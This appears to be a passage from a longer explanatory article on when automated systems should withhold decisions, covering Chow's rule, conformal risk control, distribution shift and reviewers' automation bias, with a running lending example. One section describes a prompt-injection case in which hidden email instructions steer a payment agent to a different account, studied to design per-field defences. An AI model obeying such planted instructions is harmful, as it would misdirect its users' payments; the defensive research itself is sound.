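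The rule also has to account for errors of different sizes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, base it on the expected loss on a case instead of the chance of error. With the lender's earlier costs, an approval with a 2% chance of default has an expected loss of $42, so it is worth a $25 review. A refusal with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $20, so it isn't. A review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 1.2% for approvals or 25% for refusals. These thresholds assume that a reviewer can see the mistake. Nobody reading an application today can foresee a default caused by an illness next year, so a review wouldn't prevent that loss.

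### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the lender's software has a 0.5% chance of error on each of 7,000 daily applications, 2% on another 2,000, 6% on 500 and 19% on the last 500. That makes the usual 200 errors a day. The table gives the combined cost of errors and reviews, at $500 per error.

| Applications withheld | Coverage | Error rate among decisions made | Daily cost, perfect reviewers | Daily cost, reviewers who catch three in four |
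|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The 19% group | 95% | 1.1% | $65,000 | $76,875 |
| The 6% and 19% groups | 90% | 0.8% | $62,500 | $78,125 |
| All but the 0.5% group | 70% | 0.5% | $92,500 | $113,125 |
| All | 0% | none made | $250,000 | $275,000 |

The 6% group falls between the two lines of 5% and 6.7%, so it is worth reviewing only if the reviewers are perfect.

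*Selective risk* is the error rate among the decisions a system makes. The *risk-coverage curve* plots it against coverage, the share of cases the system decides. An operator can choose any point on the curve by changing the confidence threshold below which the system withholds a decision, but improving the curve requires a better model or a better measure of its confidence.

Sometimes an operator can't measure the harm of an error and the burden of a review on the same scale, for example when an error harms a patient and a review takes up a doctor's time. The operator can then set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a different threshold. The system decides cases whose expected loss is below the threshold and withholds a decision on those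 above it.

The cutoff for withholding a decision can be higher than the target error rate. If the lender wants an error rate of at most 1%, it can decide all of the applications in the 0.5% and 2% groups, which have 75 errors in 9,000, and 300 of the 500 applications in the 6% group. That makes 93 errors in 9,300 decisions, or 1%. Because those 500 applications are equally risky, the software can pick the 300 at random, and the optimal rule allows for this.

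### Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking

Chow's rule needs a trustworthy *p* for each case. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, decisions with at least 95% confidence will be wrong at most 5% of the time. But calibration doesn't ensure that right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing which answers to withhold.

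Subramani and colleagues give the example of a model that answers half of its questions correctly, with two possible confidence estimators. The first gives every answer 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. The second gives every right answer 75% and every wrong one 25%. Although it is badly calibrated, since its 75% answers are always right, any threshold between 25% and 75% separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. But if a task requires 90% confidence, an operator who takes the second estimator's figures literally will never trust an answer.

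An operator who plugs confidence scores into Chow's formula needs scores that are calibrated and that separate right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because the operator can measure on held-out cases how often answers with 75% confidence are right and adjust the threshold accordingly. No threshold can make up for poor separation. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of decision.

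Luo and colleagues measure how well a model ranks its answers by confidence, using the area under the risk-coverage curve. They sort the answers from most to least confident, work out the error rate among the first one, the first two, the first three and so on, and average those rates. If a model gets three of four answers right and is least confident about the wrong one, the result is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.06. If it is most confident about the wrong one, its accuracy is the same but the result is 0.52. They then trained language models with a reward based on this measure, which penalized confident errors much more heavily than hesitant ones. These models had a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than models trained for accuracy or for calibration, including on kinds of task that weren't in the training.

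Without such training, the ranking can be poor. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six ways of scoring the answers of open language models on eight datasets, with tasks such as picking out names in news text and answering trivia questions. On seven of the datasets, scores based on the probabilities a model gave its own words had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62, so they were often little better than guessing. Asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed worked better, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82, but took several times as much computation.

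### When a stricter line makes things worse

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy only if the decisions it removes are less accurate than those that remain. This is because the accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy above the higher one and the accuracy in the band between them. Suppose the lender's software is right on 97% of the 1,000 decisions with a confidence between 80% and 90%, and on 95% of the 1,000 above that. Moving the threshold from 80% to 90% halves the number of decisions and lowers the accuracy from 96% to 95%.

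Doku found such a reversal in a model that predicts film ratings. The model's confidence depended on how many ratings it already had for the user and the film. For new users, withholding more of the least certain predictions, up to 25%, steadily reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For ratings made later than the training data, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than withholding nothing.

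This is probably because a count of past ratings measures how much data the model has. The count is a good guide to error when data is scarce but a poor one when people's tastes have changed, since the model's predictions may now be wrong for a user with hundreds of old ratings. Disagreement between five separately trained models was a better signal, and using it reduced the error on later ratings from 1.024 to 1.001, with only one small rise along the way. Doku also trained a classifier to recognise predictions likely to have large errors. Its AUROC was 0.71 on the training data and 0.62 on later ratings, so patterns in past errors only roughly predicted later ones.

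Some reversals come from a badly built score. On a set of online advertising data, sessions that Doku's hand-set confidence formula put in the low band had a 9.3% purchase rate, while those in the middle band had a 6.9% rate. A simple statistical model trained on the same information ordered the bands correctly.

Doku recommends sorting held-out cases into confidence bands and checking for reversals before relying on a threshold. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but the held-out cases should include some from a later period than the training data.

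Confidence scores can also pass this check and still be of little use. Doku's model for assigning hospital patients to care pathways had no reversals, but its overall accuracy was 35%. Accuracy reached 86% on the most confident 8% of patients and 93% on the top 3%, so a hospital that wanted 93% accuracy could automate only 3% of cases.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Chow's rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are right, but it has no guarantee if they are wrong. Conformal risk control takes any measure of confidence, good or bad, and uses held-out cases to find a threshold that keeps the average loss below a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops the method from conformal prediction, which produces sets of possible answers that contain the true one at a stated rate.

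Suppose the lender starts offering business loans, and its software gets 13% of them wrong. The lender has 1,000 held-out applications for which it knows the right decision, and wants at most 5% of applications to end in a wrong automatic decision. It counts what would have happened at each confidence threshold:

| Minimum confidence | Decisions made | Wrong decisions | Wrong, as a share of all 1,000 | Wrong, as a share of decisions made |
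|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 60% | 850 | 98 | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| 70% | 720 | 72 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 600 | 49 | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 450 | 21 | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 300 | 6 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The lender then takes the loosest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

*n* is the number of held-out cases. With 1,000 cases and a target of 5%, errors + 1 can be at most 50.05, so the lender can allow at most 49 errors. The lender sets the threshold at 80%, which gives exactly 49 errors. If a loss can be larger than 1, the formula uses the total loss in place of the number of errors, and the largest possible loss in place of the added 1.

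The proof starts with a hypothetical lender that knows the outcomes of all 1,001 applications, the 1,000 held-out ones and the new one. This lender could choose the loosest threshold with at most 50 errors among them. If the new application is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of being one of those errors is at most 50 / 1,001, just under 5%. The real lender doesn't know the new outcome, so it counts that outcome as an error and allows at most 49 among the held-out applications. Its threshold is at least as strict as the hypothetical lender's. A stricter threshold can only withhold more decisions, so it can't add errors, and the chance of an error stays below 5%.

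The argument works for any software, whatever the quality of its confidence scores. It requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely, and the loss never to rise as the threshold gets stricter. If the confidence scores are poor, the lender has to withhold decisions on more cases to get down to 49 errors, so coverage falls.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the average loss is at most 2 / (n + 1) below the target when losses range from 0 to 1 and have no sudden common jumps. For the lender, with 1,000 cases, that is a gap of at most about 0.2 percentage points. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid method of this kind, though the lender would gain little from it.

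The same procedure works for other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it on a model that marks gut polyps in medical images. The loss was the share of polyp pixels the model missed, and the target was 10%. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, tested it on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the target held on average, but many individual splits exceeded it.

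The theorem guarantees an average error rate, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over possible sets of held-out cases as well as new cases. The lender has only one held-out set, and if it happens to contain unusually few errors, the threshold will be too loose. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with 500 held-out cases and a 10% target, there is a 48% chance that the true error rate is above 10%.

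An operator needs a larger safety margin to be confident that the guarantee holds for its own held-out set. With a correction that Hultberg and colleagues quote from earlier work, the lender can be 90% sure of keeping its error rate below 5% if it allows 31 errors instead of 49. If it keeps adding new cases and resetting the threshold, it has the same problem as a monitor that tests every day. Hultberg and colleagues' own correction stays valid under these repeated updates and allows 26 errors. In the lender's table, either error limit raises the threshold from 80% to 90% and cuts coverage from 60% to 45%.

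### Five per cent of what?

The lender's guarantee limits wrong automatic decisions as a share of all applications, with withheld applications counted as successes. At 60% coverage, a limit of 5% of all applications allows an error rate of up to 5 / 60, or 8.3%, among automatic decisions. A customer who receives an automatic decision would presumably care about this second rate.

The method can't target that rate instead, because the rate can rise when the threshold gets stricter, as it did in Doku's examples. When that happens, the last step of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that can rise in this way, for which the method's average loss can be made arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

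*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) explains how a threshold chosen on held-out data can miss its target when the loss does not always fall as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose an operator tries many thresholds, and all but the strictest have losses above the target. On a small held-out set, one of these is likely to look acceptable by luck, and the rule picks it. The paper proves that the excess over the target is at most of the order of √(log m / n), where *m* is the number of thresholds tried and *n* is the number of held-out cases. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, its bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points, which would make a 5% target meaningless. With 10,000 cases, the bound is 1.8 points. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on the stability of the choice, meaning that adding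 or removing one held-out case changes the resulting loss very little. A loss that only falls as the threshold gets stricter is one way to ensure this.

A more direct remedy is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest. At each one, the operator calculates an upper bound on the error rate among the decisions made. The operator stops at the first threshold where the bound is above the target and uses the last one that passed. This rule prevents the operator from searching until a bad threshold passes by luck.

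For the lender, an exact bound with 90% confidence allows at most 9 errors in 300 decisions, 16 in 450 or 22 in 600. The 95% threshold passes with 6 errors. The 90% threshold fails because it has 21 errors in 450 decisions, although its measured error rate of 4.7% is below the target.

| What the lender guarantees | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of all applications, averaged over possible held-out sets | 80% | 60% |
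| At most 5% of all applications, with 90% confidence | 90% | 45% |
| At most 5% of the decisions made, with 90% confidence | 95% | 30% |

Three guarantees that could each be described as "5% errors" can differ by a factor of two in how many cases the software decides, though a finer set of thresholds would narrow the gaps.

The choice of bound also affects how often a threshold can be certified. With the simplest bound in Kotte's comparison, a threshold with 600 decisions would pass only if none of them was wrong. Kotte tried three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The simplest certified a threshold for 51 combinations, and the best, based on the same betting argument that monitors use, did so for 80. None of the certified thresholds had an error rate above its target on test cases from the same source. Over five repetitions with different random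 splits, only one of the 409 thresholds certified with the betting bound did.

### How much withholding is unavoidable

Even the best bound failed for almost nine in ten of Kotte's combinations. The main reason is that the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. If a model is wrong on a share μ (mu) of cases and the target for decisions made is α (alpha), any method has to withhold at least

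(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 cases wrong and the target error rate is 10%. At best, every withheld case is an error, so withholding *w* cases leaves 24 − *w* errors in 100 − *w* decisions. That rate is at most 10% when *w* is at least 15.6. One of Kotte's larger models had a 24% error rate when picking out names in news text. On one set of open questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so at least 78% of cases would have to be withheld to meet the same target.

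Before choosing any method, an operator can calculate the smallest share of decisions it must withhold to meet its error target. The actual share is usually much higher because confidence scores rank decisions imperfectly. For the lender's business loans, where 13% of decisions are wrong and the target is 5%, the minimum is 8.4%, compared with the 70% required by the strictest guarantee. Better confidence scores or statistical methods could bring that share closer to 8.4%, but only a more accurate model could bring it lower.

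### Bad groups inside a good average

The software errs on 2% of the lender's ordinary consumer loans, so the lender can guarantee an error rate of at most 5% on them without withholding any decisions. But the software makes the wrong decision for 11% of self-employed applicants. In principle, a 5% limit over all applicants would allow a 50% error rate in a group that makes up a tenth of them, if everyone else got the right decision.

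*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in AI agents that act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a payment with an account number, an amount and a message. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice that arrived by email, and the email contains hidden instructions to use a different account. Outside text may reasonably affect the payment message, but it should never set the account number.

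Fields such as the account or the recipient made up about 12% of all fields in the tests. A 1% limit over all fields can therefore let an attacker control about 8% of those fields (1% / 0.12). In one test with a 10% limit, the overall rate of manipulated fields was 2.9%, yet every attacked recipient or account field got through.

Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of field, and the lender could do the same for self-employed applicants. Each group then needs enough held-out cases of its own, because the 1 added in the formula has a larger effect in a small group. Even with no errors, (0 + 1) / (n + 1) can't exceed the target, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 cases. The researchers had 145 to 531 cases for recipients and accounts, depending on the model, but at most 22 for passwords and other credentials, so they pooled those with other high-risk fields.

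With a 1% limit on violations, separate thresholds for each field kept violations between 0% and 0.3% across six models, while methods with one threshold for all fields reached as much as 21.2%. Utility, which measures how much legitimate work the agent could still do, was between 9% and 15% with separate thresholds, compared with up to 43% for the single-threshold methods. These figures come from a score computed with access to the attacker's target text, which a real defence wouldn't have. With a realistic score, the same limit would probably reduce utility further.

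Separate thresholds protect only the groups that someone has defined. If the software is bad at assessing people who recently moved house and nobody has defined them as a group, the average error rate will not show the problem.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

The proof treats the new case as one of the 1,001, so it no longer holds if conditions change. The distance between the old and new data limits how far off the guarantee can be. This is usually measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probability of any event. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average can't change by more than this distance, so a 5% guarantee becomes 5% plus the distance.

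That bound is often too loose to be useful. When the self-employed share rises from 10% to 40% and nothing else changes, the distance is 30 points, so the guaranteed maximum error rate rises from 5% to 35%. In the lender's example, the error rate on its ordinary loans rose by only three points.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) reduces the distance by giving more weight to the held-out cases that are most relevant to the new one, such as recent ones. Fewer cases then count, so the limit on errors is stricter. If the lender used only its last 200 applications, it could allow 9 errors (4.5%), and with only the last 19 it could allow none. Few operators know exactly how the mix has changed, but those who do can weight the old cases to match the new mix, as the lender did when it gave self-employed cases a weight of 4. Hultberg and colleagues extend their guarantee to this situation.

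Kotte tested what happens when an operator keeps the same thresholds after a large change in the data. Kotte set the thresholds on one dataset and then ran the models on another, for example moving from names in news articles to names in social media posts. The error rate among answers given missed the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

Those were extreme cases. The models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new datasets, so even a perfect method would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of the answers. The result is a good reason to be cautious about reusing a threshold in a new setting, but it isn't an estimate of how often a threshold fails in ordinary use.

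Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome to keep the long-run error rate close to a target. It worked well when the data changed gradually. When the test data came from a later part of the same collection, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 settings, while the adjusting threshold missed it in one. In the 16 transfers, the adjusting threshold did no better than the fixed one, whatever the size of the adjustments.

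### Why outcomes for withheld cases matter

Suppose a method sees outcomes only for the decisions it makes, and conditions can change in any way. Kotte proves that such a method cannot guarantee the error rate among its decisions at all times, unless it never makes any. The failure on the 16 transfers was therefore not a matter of tuning.

As a simplified example, suppose a lender's software has withheld decisions on all restaurant loans since a bad month, and nobody recorded what it would have decided. The lender then has no evidence of how well the software would now judge these loans. If the software keeps withholding, it meets its guaranteed error rate only by making no decisions. If it starts deciding again, it may do so just when restaurants are in worse trouble than before, and the lender could not tell this from the software's records until the first loans went bad.

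The guarantee becomes possible when the operator also has outcomes for withheld cases. The software can keep making decisions in the background without carrying them out, while the operator compares them with the right answers. A type of decision is released only once there is enough evidence. Kotte built a monitor like this, and it stayed within the target in all 16 transfers.

The monitor let the models answer 65% to 97% of cases, but on easier data. The error rate was about 3% on one dataset, and Kotte had relaxed the target to 40% for another. On the 16 transfers, the monitor must have withheld at least 33% to 82% of cases.

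When lending software withholds a decision, the lender can have a reviewer decide the case and record the verdict next to what the software would have done. These records let the lender estimate how often the software would have been wrong on withheld cases, though the estimate is only as reliable as the reviewers. A lender that turns those applicants away instead gets no such evidence. Lenders also need verdicts on a sample of the applications the software refused, since repayment records never cover them.

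### Working without a full guarantee

If outcomes for withheld cases aren't available, an operator can still try to make violations less common. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small language models that choose from a list of options, such as routing a customer's message to the right department. The tests covered ten altered conditions, including new subjects, different proportions of each answer, and requests that none of the options fitted.

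The method trained a separate model to predict errors from signs such as the gap between the two likeliest options and, for the smaller model, whether the answer changed when the options were reordered. The training data included two kinds of shifted cases that weren't in the test. The method then certified a threshold by testing candidates in a fixed order from strict to loose, as described earlier. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. It exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests with a plain confidence score and the same certification, and in 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets.

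So practising on some shifts seems to help with others, although a failure in about one test in six is still a lot for anyone relying on the target. The researchers also tried applying to each case the threshold set for the most similar known conditions, but this changed little. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

The operator also has to check that a method decides enough cases, because it can easily meet a guarantee that covers only errors by withholding almost every decision. In Kotte's tests, some simple confidence thresholds had low error rates because they withheld decisions on 85% to 87% of cases.

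In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study how to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage (the share of cases the system decides) when the mix of cases has changed but the right answer for each kind of case hasn't. Guaranteeing the error rate requires old cases with known outcomes, while guaranteeing coverage requires new cases, whose outcomes needn't be known. The number of cases required grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit of what is feasible, so halving that distance takes about four times as many cases. If the operator knows only that no kind of case has become more than, say, five times as common, no amount of data is enough in general.

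The method either certifies both guarantees or reports that it can't. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 when given the exact change in the mix and only 8 when it had to estimate the change, and none of the certificates was wrong. On a real task, with questions about Wikipedia articles as the old data and questions about news stories as the new, it could not certify the guarantees. An operator who learns this before launch knows that the planned level of automation has no statistical backing, and can lower the coverage or collect more data.

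One kind of shift is easier to handle because the operator causes it. When a developer replaces an agent with a more capable version, the customers may stay the same while only the agent's behaviour changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an old agent known to be safe to limit how far the new one may depart from it. The method calculates, for each recorded action, how many times as likely the new agent is to take it as the old one. If the old agent offered refunds in 10% of complaints and the new one would do so in 20%, each recorded refund counts twice in the estimate of the new agent's risk.

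The method then looks for the highest cap on that ratio that keeps the estimated risk within the target. With a cap of 1.5, the new agent could offer refunds in about 15% of complaints, and the surrounding software would reject some of its proposals to keep it at that level. In tests on medical questions and the design of biological molecules, the method kept the risk under control from the start of use, and a moderate limit sometimes improved results by preventing wasted attempts. The guarantee depends on conditions staying the same. If customers learn that the new agent is generous with refunds and ask for them more often, the old records no longer represent the complaints it receives.

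## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

Passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person decides it better than the software would have. The lender example has so far assumed that reviewers catch three quarters of the software's errors and never overturn a right decision. Real reviewers catch a smaller share of errors and overturn some right decisions. When errors are rare, reviewers can introduce more errors than they fix.

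### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish between errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the system gave no warning. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject correct outputs.

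Reviewers who don't know the rules behind a figure have little basis for judging it, so they can both miss errors and reject correct figures. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted errors in some of them. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. One figure was correct, but seeing why also required knowing those rules, and 79% of people rejected it.

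People also rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, when they had to type in the correct figure after rejecting one. Accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours suspicious people. If only one figure in 50 were wrong, the same suspicion could make people less accurate.

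Reviewers at work usually have less time than people in experiments. In *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, however, their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so when the advice was wrong, the pathologists gave in to it more than 7% of the time.

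Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. A reviewer of the lender's ordinary decisions would be right to agree 49 times out of 50, and might reasonably stop looking closely. Fear of blame can also discourage close review. A clerk who approves the software's mistake can point to the software, but one who wrongly overrides it has to answer for the decision alone. If managers also count how many cases each clerk finishes, clerks have another reason not to override the software, because each override takes time.

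### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of the lender's decisions, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving 10, but wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which creates about 20 new errors. After paying for 1,000 reviews, the lender has about 30 errors instead of 20.

If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. Rearranged, this means

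e > f / (c + f)

For this reviewer the limit is 0.02 / 0.52, or 3.8%.

| Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Review reduces errors if the system's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 75% | 2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 30% | 43% |

The last row uses the rates for people who saw no explanations in the used-car experiment described earlier. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, well below 43%, so their review made the results worse.

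At the lender's error rate of 2%, a reviewer who overturns 2% of correct decisions would have to catch 98% of the errors just to keep the total from rising. Catching more errors therefore helps less than it seems to, and a small drop in wrongful overturns can help more. The lender's reviewers catch 150 of the 200 errors a day, but if they also overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they create 196 new errors. At $500 each, the 246 remaining errors cost $123,000 a day, compared with the $25,000 calculated earlier and $100,000 with no review.

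The result also depends on which decisions people review, because some errors cost more than others. With the lender's earlier figures, a wrong approval costs $2,100 and a wrong refusal $100. Overturning an approval therefore risks $100 to save $2,100, so the reviewer with the 50% and 2% rates reduces losses if more than about 0.2% of approvals are wrong. Overturning a refusal risks $2,100 to save $100, so reviewing refusals reduces losses only if more than about 46% of them are wrong. These thresholds don't include the reviewer's wages.

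### What the experiments found

The largest summary of such experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

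In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

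The results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate today's models. If the pattern still holds, better models make it harder for a reviewer to add anything, because there are fewer tasks on which the person outperforms the model.

Trials with professionals show how much wrong suggestions can impair their judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three cases with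 errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. So the damage came from advice that doctors chose to look at and had learned to question. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI. Half of the cases contained planted errors, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept.

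An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. The radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

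The direction of an error can also affect whether reviewers correct an AI less fully than a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for other factors, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

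Teachers who saw the AI as able and responsible were more likely to leave the harsh mark alone. The mark was three points off and the information needed to correct it was on the page, but teachers closed only about half of the gap even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. Reviewers' marks move towards a suggested mark, whoever suggested it, and the AI label made this somewhat worse.

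Ordinary participants can defer to an AI much more. In a hiring experiment (University of Washington, 2025), people showed little bias without AI advice, but followed the picks of a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, suggests that such results overstate the problem among professionals. Of the nine studies that found automation bias, five used paid online workers, who earn more by working fast. All four studies that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. But the radiologists and doctors above were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise offers only partial protection.

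People sometimes reject correct advice from a system more often than they accept wrong advice (automation bias). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also found that judges often override recommendations. How much harm either tendency does depends on the system's error rate. If a system is usually right, people have many more chances to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

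Companies increasingly have AI programs comment on code changes before a developer approves them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study with expert developers in which these comments increased the number of minor problems reviewers found, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save time. The comments drew the developers' attention to what the AI had noticed, which wasn't where the worst bugs were.

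### Where people improved on the machine

Combining social workers' judgement with a risk score worked in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in families reported to a US county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers had to decide quickly which families to investigate, and could investigate only about 30%. For a random set of families, the teams could also see, but did not have to follow, a score from 1 to 20 estimating the chance that the service would take the child into foster care within two years.

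Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The notes from their discussions suggest that the score summarised a long family history, which left the teams more time for recent changes. Nearly all of the improvement came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty.

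Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had chosen the families. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams using the score did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The teams therefore probably improved on the score, but the trial does not prove it. The trial does show that the score helped the teams, and this evidence is much stronger because the researchers assigned the families at random when they compared teams with and without the score.

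The score used past records, while the social workers also had the new allegation and details of the family's present situation. Most reviewers in the experiments had no such extra information. In the used-car experiment, for example, people and the AI saw the same listings. The lender's reviewers would be in the social workers' position if they could phone applicants or ask for a bank statement. If they only read the application that the software has already processed, they are more like the people judging cars.

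Individual skill matters too. *Man and machine* describes research in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm advising them. It also reports that characteristics such as a defendant's race and employment predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice, and that Black convicts received longer sentences. Letting judges override an algorithm therefore allows them to apply their prejudices as well as their knowledge.

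### Can a rule requiring human review make things worse?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore give agencies a reason to use flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When a decision turns out to be wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved it, although that official had little chance of catching the error.

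His alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have to be able to examine and approve the justification and evidence before the system went into use. The lender's arithmetic supports putting the burden of proof on the agency, because nobody can know whether a review does more good than harm without measuring how often reviewers catch errors and how often they create them.

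Green's evidence is weakest when applied to all human review. People did improve on the machine in some of the experiments, and better design might help them do so elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual remedies. Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the software's, give a reason whether they agree or disagree, and have enough time to think. Their training should include cases the software is known to have got wrong, managers should check a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the software, and overriding it shouldn't harm anyone's career. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

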